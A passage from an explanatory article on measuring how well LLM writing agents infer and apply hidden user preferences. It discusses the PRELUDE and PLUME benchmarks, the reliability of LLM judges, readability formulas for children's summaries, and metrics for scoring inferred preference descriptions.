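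An LLM judge gives both scores in that pair, so a quirk of the judge could make them agree. For example, if GPT-4o had an odd idea of what counts as personification, that could affect how it rated both the descriptions and the texts. But in the full results, the length of the preference description, which needs no judge, correlates with component match at 0.71 in PLUME. An agent that received more components had a longer description, and its texts showed more of the components. The shared judge therefore can't explain most of the 0.73 correlation. Because length does almost as well, the 0.73 is also little evidence that the similarity rating is any better than counting characters.

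The study supports the fairly narrow conclusion that component match rises as an agent receives more of the true preference. Every agent had a correct, though sometimes incomplete, description in the researcher's own wording. The study doesn't test how the scores behave when an agent has to infer the preference and may get parts of it wrong or describe them differently. It also didn't involve human readers, so it can't show whether people would see the same components in the texts.

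Better measurement also doesn't explain all of the rise from 0.42 in PRELUDE to 0.73 in PLUME. Correlations shrink when the things being compared hardly vary. On PRELUDE's emails, an agent with no information scores only 0.71 points below the oracle on component match, and the score's correlation with preference similarity is 0.18. On PLUME's emails, the gap is 2.86 points and the correlation is 0.79. The two papers also weight preferences differently. If every subset of a preference's components became one agent, the six-component news preference accounts for 64 of the 138 agents in PRELUDE's summary task and the single-component film preference for two, whereas PLUME counts every preference equally.

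### A scale from floor to ceiling

A component match score of 1.07 or an edit cost of 32,974 tokens means little without knowing what is possible. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues therefore place each method between the no-preference baseline, at 0%, and the oracle, at 100%:

share of the gap closed = (method − baseline) / (oracle − baseline)

For a cost, where lower is better, it is easier to reverse both subtractions, which leaves the result unchanged. On PRELUDE's summaries, the best method was a version of CIPHER that combines five earlier preferences. It caused 32,974 tokens of edits, against 48,269 with no learning and 6,573 for the oracle:

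(48,269 − 32,974) / (48,269 − 6,573) = 15,295 / 41,696 ≈ 37%

Gao and colleagues describe the same result as a 31% reduction in edits. That figure compares the saving with all the editing, including edits still needed when GPT-4 knew the preference. The 37% compares the saving only with the editing that knowing the preference could remove. On emails, the best version of CIPHER closed 78% of the gap. Scores can also be negative, and the agent that kept revising a single preference for all documents scored −23% on summaries.

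Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that PROSE outperforms CIPHER by 33%, by which they mean 33 percentage points of the gap between the baseline and the oracle. Averaged over both tasks and four models, the component match score was −1.00 for the baseline, 0.14 for CIPHER, 1.07 for PROSE and 1.83 for the oracle. CIPHER therefore closed 40% of the gap and PROSE closed 73%.

The scale is unreliable when the floor and ceiling are close together. On PRELUDE's emails, one version of CIPHER had a component match score of 1.04, between a baseline (the floor) of 0.86 and an oracle (the ceiling) of 1.57. It therefore closed 25% of the gap, but the standard error of 0.12 in CIPHER's score alone equals 17 percentage points. The ceiling also depends on the writing model. A model that is bad at applying preferences has a low oracle score, so a method can close most of the gap and still produce texts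 that don't fit.

### How far LLM judges agree with people

The component match score depends on a judge whose assessments of texts roughly match people's. Studies from 2025 and 2026 report anything from near-perfect agreement between judges and people to almost none, largely because they give judges different tasks.

A model judge agrees most with people when both apply the same written criteria to texts that differ clearly. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), human annotators and a judge based on Qwen2.5-32B scored 2,830 pairs of answers against criteria specific to each user. They favoured the same answer in 97.5% of pairs, and in nearly all the others the judge gave both answers the same score. But the pairs were easy to tell apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the better answers an average of 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12. The judge's averages were 0.86 and 0.39, a much smaller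 difference.

*PREF* tests judges on preferences about content. For example, a user who dislikes fish might ask for a Japanese dish. Each question has four answers, only one of which is satisfactory. Judges that first listed criteria for the user picked the right answer for 92% to 98% of 200 questions. *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026) had nine computer science graduate students read a user's profile and choose the more personalised and useful of two answers. Across 419 judgements, the LLM judge agreed with the majority in 90% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.80. The students were guessing what somebody else would want, so this shows that the judge's choices are close to other readers' guesses about the user.

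The results were far worse when Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, asked whether personalisation had improved an answer at all. They took facts about real users from past conversations and had five models each write one answer with the relevant facts and one without. Three annotators rated their preference from 1 (strongly preferred the generic answer) to 5 (strongly preferred the personalised one), with 3 meaning no preference. Their average rating was 3.18. All five LLM judges had higher averages, from 3.41 to 4.02. The rank correlation between the judges' ratings and the average human rating was between 0.11 and 0.38.

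Those correlations are low partly because the annotators' own ratings correlated with each other at only 0.325. If a fourth person agreed with the others to the same degree, their ratings should correlate with the average of the three at about 0.44. The best judges, at 0.36 to 0.38, were not far below that, while the worst were much less useful than another person would have been. Much of the disagreement is therefore about taste, and a better judge wouldn't remove it.

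The judge with the highest correlation, Llama 3.3 70B, also inflated its ratings the most. This needn't distort a comparison of methods. If a judge adds the same amount to every score, or shrinks all differences by the same factor, the floor-to-ceiling scale cancels the error. The scale can't cancel an error that favours a particular kind of text. Zhang and colleagues found that several judges gave higher ratings to answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, as in "Given your interest in machine learning", while this made little difference to the human annotators' ratings. Models that mentioned such facts more often in their own answers also rewarded them more as judges, with a correlation of 0.90, although that comes from only five models. A judge of children's summaries might similarly overrate a text full of exclamation marks and words like "yummy".

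The annotators in these studies stood in for users, whereas Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, interviewed 21 researchers who had used a tool that writes personalised reports on scientific literature. The participants were satisfied with 73% of what the tool produced, including its profiles of their interests and its suggestions for each report. Four LLM judges then predicted which outputs the participants had liked, using the same background material and six examples. For each type of complaint, the test set contained two liked outputs for every disliked one, and no judge did significantly better than the two-thirds accuracy of always answering "liked".

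This test was hard by design, because one of the two liked outputs was the one most similar in style to the disliked output. It also had few participants and a strict correction for multiple comparisons, so it could have missed a modest ability in the judges. These judges had to work out what each person wanted, whereas PLUME's judge receives the preference component in words. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using a judge to predict satisfaction than against using one to look for a simile. Even so, many researchers don't check whether their judges are reliable. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from a 2025 conference and found that 17 used LLM judges, but only ten of those tested the judges' reliability.

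Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had 16 people compare texts from different methods. They preferred PROSE combined with imitation of the user's earlier texts over imitation alone in 69% of comparisons, and over CIPHER in 92%. The component match score ranks the three methods in the same order. This supports using the score to rank methods that differ a lot, but it doesn't test the verdicts on individual components.

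#### Judging style when the right answer is known

Another way to test a judge is to ask it a question about style that has a known answer. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, showed judges a reference text and asked which of two other texts was closer to it in style. They used 636 cases from eight kinds of writing, including emails, news and song lyrics. The best judge, gpt-4.1, was right 96% of the time when the wrong text came from a different kind of writing, but 81% of the time when both texts were of the same kind but by different authors.

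In the hardest condition, which is also the closest to a test of personalisation, a model wrote both texts, one after seeing a sample of the author's work and one without it. As the judge, gpt-4.1 was right in 68% of cases. BLEU, an older score that counts shared word sequences, was right in 63%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the judge's errors may have arisen because the writing model failed to pick up the author's style from the sample. Small judges did worse than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 28% of the time across the three conditions, which suggests a systematic mistake, because a judge that simply couldn't recognise style would score about 50%.

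A rating scale with few levels can also produce many ties. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (2025) had a judge rate single texts from 1 to 5 for their similarity to an author's examples. Most texts got the same rating and counted as ties, so the judge's accuracy was 55% on one collection and 20% on another. The component match score also uses five levels, but averaging over four components gives 17 possible values, which makes ties less likely.

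#### When the judge and the agent look for the same things

A judge can also favour a method because both work in the same way. In *PersonalBench*, Sawant (2026) had a model imitate 50 bloggers. In one method, the model read some of a blogger's posts, described their style, and then wrote from that description. To score the results, a judge from a different model family also read the blogger's posts, listed five distinctive traits and checked how many appeared in the new text. The description method scored 0.54, which was the highest of the four methods tested and higher than the 0.43 scored by the bloggers' own unseen posts.

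The judge rated imitations as more like the author than the author's own writing, which shouldn't happen. Sawant attributes this to circularity, since the method and the judge both relied on features that language models tend to pick out. A separate program trained to recognise authors showed almost no difference between the methods. The judge's list of traits also changed substantially when it was run again on the same blogger.

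Comparing the imitation's score with the floor and ceiling would have revealed the problem without the second program. Posts by other bloggers (the floor) scored 0.39 on the same traits, only 0.04 below the real author (the ceiling). The score hardly distinguished the author from strangers, so it wasn't measuring the author's style. The imitation would have closed about 410% of the gap between floor and ceiling.

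PLUME avoids part of this problem because the researcher fixes the components in advance, so no judge has to extract them. But GPT-4o played the user, judged the texts and was one of the four agents. If GPT-4o associates children's books with a particular style, it can write in that style as the agent and score it highly as the judge, whether or not a parent would choose the result.

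## How can a summary for young children be checked without a language model as judge?

A program can check some parts of a preference by counting, without a judge. PLUME's ampersands, for example, are easy to count. The children's preference that Gao and colleagues wrote is harder to check this way, and counting settles some of its six components more fully than others.

| Component | What a program can count | What the count leaves open |
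|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | Words per sentence | Very little, once the researcher has set a limit |
| Interactive | Questions, uses of "you" | Whether a child could answer the questions |
| Targeted to young children | Word length, the age at which people learn each word | Whether a child would understand the text |
| Positive | Cheerful and gloomy words | Whether the story as a whole is cheerful |
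| Playful language | Exclamation marks, rhymes | Whether any of it is fun |
| Storytelling | Almost nothing | Whether there are characters and a plot |

Even a check on sentence length requires deciding what counts as short. *On the Automatic Generation and Simplification of Children's Stories* (Valentini, Weber and colleagues, 2023) used 1,026 picture books for ages 2 to 5, whose sentences average 9.4 words. The sentences in GPT-4's fairy tale about the diamond heist were about twice as long. Texts for older children vary more. *LittleLearner* (Li, Zeller and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter for US elementary school material (up to about age 11) on real school passages. The elementary passages it kept averaged 13.3 words per sentence, and the ones it rejected averaged 21.7. A ten-word limit would suit a five-year-old but rule out much of what ten-year-olds read, and PRELUDE's "young children"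 doesn't specify an age.

### The Flesch formula

Readability formulas combine sentence length with some measure of word difficulty. The best known is Flesch reading ease, where a higher score means an easier text:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Suppose the budget article contains the sentence "Parliament approved the national budget on Tuesday after a lengthy debate." It has 11 words and 21 syllables:

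206.835 − 1.015 × 11 − 84.6 × (21 / 11) ≈ 34.2

A version for children might be "The leaders talked for a long time. Then they chose how to spend the money." This has 15 words in two sentences, and 17 syllables:

206.835 − 1.015 × 7.5 − 84.6 × (17 / 15) ≈ 103.3

A score of 34 is usually interpreted as college level, and anything above 90 as easy for an average 11-year-old. Shorter words account for nearly 66 of the 69 points between the two versions, and shorter sentences for fewer than 4.

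The text "The House passed the bill. It caps the debt and cuts the rate of tax." also has 15 words in two sentences, but every word has one syllable, so it scores 114.6 and counts as easier than the children's version. A five-year-old knows a house as a place to live and a cap as something to wear, and would not understand either sentence. Shuffling the words within each sentence would not change the score.

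The Flesch scale also has no level below that of an 11-year-old. The Spache formula is meant for younger readers, up to about age 10. It replaces syllables with a list of roughly 1,000 familiar words, and in its original form gives a school grade:

grade = 0.141 × (words / sentences) + 0.086 × (percentage of unfamiliar words) + 0.839

The children's version has no unfamiliar words and scores at grade 1.9, about age 7. But a word list doesn't distinguish between meanings either, so it counts "house" and "cut" as familiar whatever they mean.

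*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight such formulas with readers' ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The correlation was 0.29 for Flesch reading ease and 0.16 for the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which weights the same two quantities differently. The highest correlation for any formula was 0.37, for Dale-Chall, which uses a list of 3,000 familiar words. Five LLM judges did better, at 0.45 to 0.56. The summaries were for adults, and Cachola and colleagues say that their conclusions don't cover suitability for an age group.

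However, they print a text from a science journal for children that scores grade 16 (university level) on Flesch-Kincaid, and a medical abstract full of unexplained abbreviations that scores grade 10. They blame the first score on long words such as "electricity", but the first three sentences of that text average 30 words. Cutting them to ten words each, without changing the vocabulary, would lower the grade by nearly eight. A young child probably would struggle with that text, as its high score suggests, so the score for the medical abstract is the more worrying error.

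### At what age do children know a word?

Age of acquisition, the age at which people typically learn a word, is a better measure of word difficulty than length. The standard English figures date from 2012. Researchers asked adults online at what age they had first understood each of about 30,000 words, and averaged at least 18 answers per word.

The 2012 ages are for understanding a word when someone else says it. Green, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print*, asked adults when they could first read and write 11,074 of the earliest-learned words, and these ages were higher on average than the 2012 ones. Which ages to use therefore depends on whether the child reads the summary or listens to it. In the budget case a parent would probably read it aloud, so the 2012 ages fit better.

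The alternatives to relying on adults' memories of early childhood have problems of their own. In the largest set of direct tests, US schoolchildren answered multiple-choice questions on about 44,000 word meanings. Green and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.76 between these results and the adults' estimates. But the tests went up in steps of two school grades, which *Corpus-based age of word acquisition* describes as too coarse for words that children learn early. A newer database by Compton, Rueckl and colleagues (2026), presented in *The developmental English Lexicon Project (d-ELP)*, covers 9,961 words and draws on 1,907 children in grades 1 to 5. However, it measures whether children could read a word aloud, which they can do with a word like "tax" without knowing what it means.

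The most direct method is to ask children what the words mean. In *Word meaning types acquired before vs. after age 5*, researchers read sentences to children aged 5 to 8 and asked what a word in each one meant. The test included 29 meanings that depend on verbal explanation. Before first grade, "subtract" was the only one of these that any child knew, and by second grade some children knew five. "Budget" and "debt" are probably of this type, so a summary for a five-year-old would have to explain them through something the child has seen or done.

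Different ways of scoring a text from the ages at which children learn its words can disagree. Valentini and colleagues had three models that were current in 2023, including GPT-3.5, write 750 stories for young children. The average word in them had an age of acquisition between 4.6 and 4.8 years, almost the same as in the picture books. But every story contained words that children learn after age six. That test was a little unfair, because each story had to include five words from the 6-to-9 range, but more than 95% of the picture books also failed it, so a ban on harder words is too strict. A compromise is to limit the share of hard words. Li and colleagues discarded a web page if more than 5% of its words had an age of acquisition above 12. On 460 school passages, age of acquisition separated the grades better than Flesch-Kincaid, Dale-Chall or sentence length, but not well enough to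 use alone, so they added classifiers trained on an LLM judge's labels.

Simpler vocabulary is not always better for a child. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) compares picture stories by models and by German children, and warns that text with a thin vocabulary could hold back children's own language, though its evidence covers only the texts and not their effect on children. Many children's stories are also meant to teach a word. The storytelling robot in *ELLA* (2026) uses GPT-5 to write stories for ages 4 to 6 in which a new word is explained and appears at least three times. A score that rewards simple vocabulary would mark the story down each time the word appeared.

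### Can models write for a stated school grade?

Oh, Whang and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom AI*, used readability formulas both to train models and to test them. They divided readers into six levels, from grades 1–2 to adults, and assigned each text to a level by a vote among seven formulas. At most 1.2% of GPT-4o's ordinary answers to questions were at the lowest level. They then trained six versions of GPT-4o-mini, one per level, on answers that the formulas had sorted. On average, these versions hit the intended level 36 percentage points more often than models that were only given an instruction in the prompt.

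Part of that improvement follows from the design, since Oh and colleagues used the same formulas to select the training texts and to score the results. They held back one formula as a check, but it also combines word length and sentence length. Their survey of 108 adults is better evidence. Participants read six answers to the same question and matched each one to a level. Their order agreed well with the intended one (Kendall's tau was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). This supports the order of the levels, but doesn't establish that a six-year-old could follow the easiest answers, because no children took part. One participant gave the lowest mark for comprehensibility to an answer about a technical computing concept, saying that the explanation was clear but young children would struggle with the concept itself.

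When models are only instructed to write simply, their text tends to get easier but not easy enough. *RephQA* (2025) reports that most models missed a Flesch-Kincaid target when they answered questions about public health. In *Right at My Level* (2026), models had to rewrite encyclopedia text so that every word stayed within a language learner's vocabulary. For beginners in English, they scored 42.6% on average, compared with 20.2% for the original text. Both studies predate the models released in the second half of 2026, and neither is about children.

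### Testing whether readers understand

The surest way to find out whether readers understand a text is to ask them questions about it. Researchers at Google did this in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025). They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either an original text, on subjects such as law and biology, or a model's simplified version, then asked them multiple-choice questions. Those who read the simplified version got 3.9 percentage points more of the answers right. A study with a few dozen readers would probably have missed such a modest gain.

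Someone has to ask a five-year-old the questions aloud. ELLA's robot asks the child three questions after each story: a general one (such as whether the child liked it), one about a particular event, and one that invites the child to use the new word in another situation. Only the last two test understanding. After the budget story, a parent could ask who chose how to spend the money.

Comprehension also depends on whether the child is still listening. *Classic4Children* (2025), which adapts Chinese literary classics, treats vivid characters and a concise plot as needs separate from readability, and no formula measures either.

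### Whether the facts survive

*How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) measures accuracy by rating three types of change from the original article. In the budget story, leaving out the long debate would be a deletion, adding "everyone cheered" an insertion, and replacing "Parliament" with "the leaders" a substitution. Each type gets 0 if the change is trivial, 1 if it matters but the main idea survives, and 2 if it alters the main idea.

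In one study, four models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, adapted 12 news articles for five audiences, producing 480 versions. The youngest audience was aged 16 to 24. An LLM judge rated the versions and found no deletion that altered the main idea. People checked 40 of the versions and agreed with the judge every time.

The versions preserved individual facts less well. A researcher and a journalist picked out the two to four facts in each article that a reader most needed, 31 in all. A smaller model, trained to recognise whether one passage implies another, then checked each version for each fact. Its verdicts matched human ones in 91% of 103 cases. On average, the versions kept between 71% (Qwen3-32B) and 80% (DeepSeek Flash) of the essential facts. An explicit instruction to change only the form raised this by 3 to 9 percentage points. One version for young readers explained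 a plan to turn empty buildings into affordable housing, but left out that safety rules would still apply. With so few facts per article, the limit of 120 to 180 words can't be the main reason for the losses. The sample of articles is small, however, and a text for five-year-olds would have to leave out more.

A test for missing facts doesn't detect invented ones, which are the greater danger when a model turns news into a story. Finding those would require the reverse check, which is whether the article supports each sentence of the summary. This would raise many false alarms for a children's story, because the article doesn't contain "quiet as mice" or an explanation of what a parliament does. Someone would have to separate harmless additions like these from claims about what happened, such as GPT-4's statement that the robbers hurt the father "accidentally".

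Simplification also tends to remove words that express doubt. According to *RephQA*, models that did simplify their answers often dropped qualifiers. A summary might shorten "Police think he did it" to "he did it", which scores higher on the Flesch scale but may be false.

### Adding these checks to a hidden-preference test

Counts, such as words per sentence, are most useful on the simulated user's own texts, before any agent has seen them. If the user is supposed to like short sentences but writes long ones, a researcher can find out in seconds and correct the user's prompt. Counts are also independent of the judge, so they can reveal its errors, such as a score of +2 for "short sentences" on a text that averages 18 words per sentence.

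Comparing the oracle with the no-preference baseline shows which counts are worth keeping. If the oracle's summaries score no higher on the Flesch scale than the baseline's, the formula isn't measuring this preference.

It is safer to measure how far a summary's Flesch score is from the user's typical score than to aim for the highest score, which isn't always the best fit. When Gröner and Chiou had summaries edited for children, the versions edited by people averaged 63.6 and GPT-4o's averaged 76.8, so an agent that aimed for the highest score would have moved away from what people wrote.

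The scores can also favour the wrong agent. On the budget article, an agent that knows its reader is a child may use the word "parliament" four times while explaining it, and each use lowers the Flesch score. An agent that has only noted "likes brief, cheerful texts" can score higher by not mentioning parliament.

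## How do you measure whether the model has identified the preference?

If an agent writes down what it thinks the user wants, a researcher can compare that note with the hidden preference without evaluating the agent's other texts. PRELUDE checks which of the test's preferences the note resembles most. In PLUME, an LLM judge rates how close the note is to the hidden preference.

### Preference accuracy

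Gao and colleagues treat identification as a multiple-choice question. In round t, the agent writes its draft from an inferred preference fₜ, and the document comes from source dₜ. The program uses BERTScore, the measure of similar meaning, to compare fₜ with every true preference in the test. The round counts as correct if the closest one belongs to the document's source:

preference accuracy = (1/T) × Σ 1[dₜ = argmax over d in S of BERTScore(fₜ, F(d))]

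T is the number of rounds, S is the set of sources and F(d) is the true preference for source d. The square bracket equals 1 when the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing would be right in 20% of rounds for the five types of summary and 25% for the four types of email.

In round 115, which had a news article, CIPHER's description was "Simplified, childlike storytelling with playful language and imagery". The program compares it with all five preferences:

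| True preference for | What it shares with the description |
|---|---|
| News articles | "storytelling", "playful language", and "young children" for "childlike" |
| Reddit posts | "narrative", which is close to "storytelling" |
| Wikipedia pages | Nothing |
| Paper abstracts | "simple English", which is close to "simplified" |
| Film reviews | Nothing |

The news preference shares the most with the description and should get the highest BERTScore, so the round counts as correct. But the description omits the short sentences, the interactivity and the positive tone, and it adds imagery, which isn't in the preference. An agent that listed all six components would have earned the same point, and one that wrote only "stories for kids" probably would have too. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues object to the measure because it gives partial and complete descriptions the same credit, so an agent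 could reach 100% while missing half of every preference.

The result also depends on the alternative preferences in the test. If the researcher added a sixth preference for "bedtime stories with rich imagery", the same description might be closer to the new preference and score 0, even though it describes the user's preference just as well. Accuracy figures from tests with different sets of preferences are therefore not comparable.

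CIPHER can give a wrong answer in PRELUDE even when its notes are accurate, because it may look up a note about another type of document. The agent also can't know the preference for a source before seeing a document from that source, so its answers in at least five of the 200 summary rounds depend on luck.

### The email rerun

Preference accuracy works best when the true preferences are far apart, but PRELUDE's four email preferences aren't. Two ask for something "professional" and mention a closing, and the other two ask for an "informal" or "casual" style. Suppose the user wants emails that are "engaging, personalized, professional tone, thankful closing", and the agent describes this preference as "professional, with a polite closing". The description is fair, but it may be closer to the other professional preference, which includes "respectful" and "professional greeting and closing".

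Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues reran PRELUDE and told every agent which source each document came from. These are their results for emails. The BERTScore column measures how similar the agent's description is to the true preference, and its values can be negative.

| Agent | Preference accuracy | BERTScore | Component match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty description | 0.25 | −0.37 | 0.86 |
| CIPHER, using one earlier preference | 0.03 | −0.16 | 1.04 |
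| CIPHER, using five | 0.25 | −0.08 | 1.09 |
| PROSE | 0.01 | −0.22 | 1.10 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.57 |

The agent with the empty description got 0.25 because an empty description gives the same comparison in every round, so the program always picks the same preference, which is right for one source in four. PROSE got 0.01, far below guessing, even though its texts fitted the preferences better and its descriptions were closer to the right preference than an empty one.

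Overlap between the preferences is unlikely to fully explain the score of 0.01, though Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest it may be the cause. If overlap made every description look like the same preference, the program would still be right for the source with that preference, and the score would be 0.25. A score of 0.01 means that nearly every description, for all four sources, was closest to a wrong preference. The preferences also overlapped in the original experiment, where Gao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 36% to 49% for CIPHER on emails, even though CIPHER wasn't told the source. CIPHER's accuracy on summaries was similar in the two experiments, at 48% to 57% in the original and 46% to 61% in the rerun. Something specific to the email rerun probably lowered the scores, such as the way the agents worded their descriptions or a mistake in matching descriptions to sources,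 so the 0.01 is poor evidence that PROSE learned nothing about the users' emails.

Reporting the BERTScore directly would avoid the multiple-choice problem, but it doesn't rank the methods well either. In the rerun on summaries, PROSE's descriptions scored 0.01 and those of CIPHER with one earlier preference scored 0.13, even though PROSE's texts had the better component match (1.18 against 0.74). Length may partly explain this. In PLUME's summary task, the descriptions GPT-4o wrote with PROSE averaged 447 characters, compared with 61 for CIPHER and 121 for the true preferences. BERTScore averages over all the words, so every phrase without a counterpart in the true preference lowers the score.

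### Preference similarity

For PLUME, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice question with a rating. GPT-4o compares how the inferred preference and the true one would each affect a person's writing, then rates their similarity on a five-point scale from 0 ("not at all similar") to 4 ("extremely similar"). A partly correct description can get an intermediate score, and other users' preferences don't affect the result.

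The oracle's description is the true preference, so the judge compares two identical texts and should always choose 4. The judge's scores averaged 3.86 for summaries and 3.89 for emails. If the judge was never off by more than one level, it gave a 3 in about one comparison in eight. That error is small compared with the gap between the oracle and the methods that had to learn the preference, which scored around 1.5. But it is a reason not to rely on differences of a tenth of a point.

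The rating is also insensitive to irrelevant additions. PROSE's last step removes parts of a description that the user's earlier texts don't support. For the user who wanted children's books, it removed "mention geographical context early in a simple manner" and "include personal details about characters", which suited only particular articles. This step shortened the descriptions that Qwen2.5-72B wrote for summaries from an average of 937 characters to 628, but raised preference similarity only from 1.57 to 1.60. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues explain that the removed parts rarely contradicted the true preference and hardly changed the generated texts, so they are hard to detect with the current measures. A user who opened the description to correct it would notice them at once.

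Preference similarity rose with component match when agents received correct parts of the true preference. The relationship is much looser when agents have to infer the preference, as these averages over both PLUME tasks and four models show:

| Agent | Preference similarity | Component match |
|---|---|---|
| No-preference baseline | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| CIPHER, using one earlier preference | 1.44 | 0.14 |
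| PROSE | 1.49 | 1.07 |
| Imitation of the user's earlier texts | 0.00 | 1.37 |
| PROSE plus imitation | 1.37 | 1.49 |
| Oracle | 3.87 | 1.83 |

CIPHER and PROSE score about the same on similarity, but PROSE's texts fit the user's preference far better. On emails with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, CIPHER had the higher similarity (1.32 against 0.91), but PROSE had the higher component match (0.78 against −0.01).

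Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues found a likely reason in their logs. When the true preference was broad, such as "write in the style of a tweet", the models often replaced it with several narrower instructions, such as using emojis for emphasis and one or two hashtags. Following those instructions will produce something like a tweet, but a judge comparing them with the true preference will find only a partial match. It is debatable whether the model has identified the preference in such cases. Its instructions describe features of the user's writing but not the style that connects them, so they would be little help if the next tweet needed neither emojis nor hashtags.

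### Checking one claim at a time

A single rating doesn't show which parts of a description are right. In *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) shortened a user's long profile for a particular task, such as writing emails. To check the short version's accuracy, they had an LLM judge split it into claims and compare each one with the long profile. The judge labelled each claim as supported, contradicted, not found or too vague to check.

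The judge found support for 97.5% of the claims. About 1.9% were not in the long profile, 0.2% contradicted it and 0.4% were too vague, based on the other rates that Liu and colleagues report.

These figures show that the method rarely invents anything, but not that the profiles were right about the users. A model wrote the long profiles from the users' conversations and could have missed or misunderstood things. Liu and colleagues therefore also checked the profiles against their benchmark, PersonaMem-v2, which records the preference that matters for each question. The long profiles contained that preference, at least in a general form, for only 34.0% of the questions, and the short ones for 30.2%. When the long profile contained it, the short one kept it in 83.3% of cases. Most of the loss therefore happened before the shortening, where the claim-by-claim check couldn't detect it.

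If the short profiles contained only preferences kept from the long ones, they would have contained the preference for 28.3% of the questions (83.3% of 34.0%), not 30.2%. For the remaining 1.9%, the judge found the preference in the short profile but not in the long one it came from. Either the judge was inconsistent or the shortening added a claim that happened to be true. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) study what an agent's behaviour reveals about the information it holds on a user. They give no credit for a claim that merely happens to be true of the user. The claim must match the information the agent holds and follow from something the agent did.

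In a test with a hidden preference, the researcher can run the same check against the preference itself. Suppose CIPHER had written its "simplified, childlike storytelling" description after seeing only the fairy tale about the diamond heist. Marked by hand, its five claims come out like this:

| Claim | Compared with the hidden preference | Compared with the fairy tale |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified | Supported, since the text is for young children | Supported by the vocabulary |
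| Childlike | Supported | Supported |
| Storytelling | Supported | Supported |
| Playful language | Supported | Supported |
| Imagery | Not found | Supported by the treasure chest of diamonds |

Precision is the share of the agent's claims that are right, and recall is the share of the true components that the agent found. The description's precision against the hidden preference is 4/5. Its recall is 3/6, because it covers the young audience, the storytelling and the playful language but not the other three components. A lenient judge might accept "simplified" as a general version of "short sentences" and raise recall to 4/6. An empty description would have a recall of 0, so it could no longer beat PROSE.

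The agent's precision is 5/5 when measured against the fairy tale. The tale contains the imagery that the agent listed but not the short sentences that it left out. A researcher who compares the agent's list with both the user's texts and the hidden preference can tell whether the agent misread the texts or the texts misrepresented the preference. If the researcher compares the list only with the hidden preference, both problems look like the agent's mistake.

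Researchers who work with real users usually have only evidence of their preferences. In *GISTBench*, Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues (2026) had models describe people's interests from their viewing and reading histories. They used precision to penalise invented interests and recall to penalise missed ones, but counted an interest as real if the history contained enough signs of it, such as likes and long viewing times. When they applied the same measures to 593 people who had answered a survey, the history-based and survey-based model rankings correlated at 0.67. Behaviour was therefore a reasonable guide to what people reported, but not a substitute for it.

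Another approach is to test whether the description helps a model recognise the user. In *ReflectRec*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave a model a description of someone's taste in films and a list of 50 titles, and asked it to pick out the ten or so that the person had watched. The score is the share of watched films it found. They argue that a judge who rates descriptions directly will favour abstract, well-written ones, but that an abstract description gives little help in choosing between 50 films. A description could pass by quoting the titles without saying anything about taste, so the prompt discourages quoting them. In the children's case, a model could use only the agent's note to try to pick out the user's summaries from a pile by several people. This would again test the note against the user's texts. It would also be too easy if nobody else in the pile wrote for children, because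 the result depends on the alternatives, as it does with preference accuracy.

### Agents that state no preference

Some agents never write a description of the user's preference. They look up the user's earlier texts, put them in the prompt and imitate them. Gao and colleagues leave the accuracy of such agents blank. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give theirs a preference similarity of 0.00, the same as an agent that learned nothing, even though its texts closed 84% of the gap between the no-preference baseline and the oracle, more than PROSE's did. A blank is better because there was no description to score, and a zero would put the agent last in a ranking by preference similarity for a reason unrelated to what it had learned.

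One remedy is to ask the agent afterwards what it thinks the user wants. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) did this in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, a text adventure with hidden rules. In one task, the kind of guardian at a castle determines which weapon defeats it. The model reads accounts of earlier fights and then faces a new guardian. A judge scored the model's explanation of the rule from 0 to 2 against the true rule. The judge agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues separately measured how often the model won and how few attempts it needed, so that trying every weapon in turn earned no credit.

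The explanation and play scores had a correlation of 0.54 across six models and eight tasks, and 0.85 for the seven people who tried some of the tasks. Many of the models' results had an explanation score near zero, but play in those cases ranged from poor to fairly good. A researcher who looked only at the explanations would have concluded that those models had learned nothing useful.

Judging the model only by how well it plays could also mislead, because some of its success probably came from copying. Zheng and colleagues varied how many accounts of earlier fights the model could read. A model that wins because it has worked out the rule should improve until the accounts are sufficient to determine the rule, then level off. This happened in several tasks. In another, performance peaked while the evidence was still incomplete and then fell. It tracked the odds of picking the right weapon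 at random from those mentioned in the accounts, which are highest when the accounts mention few weapons. In an earlier benchmark, *MIRAGE* (2024), models also often handled new cases by relying on similar examples they had seen, without needing the correct rule.

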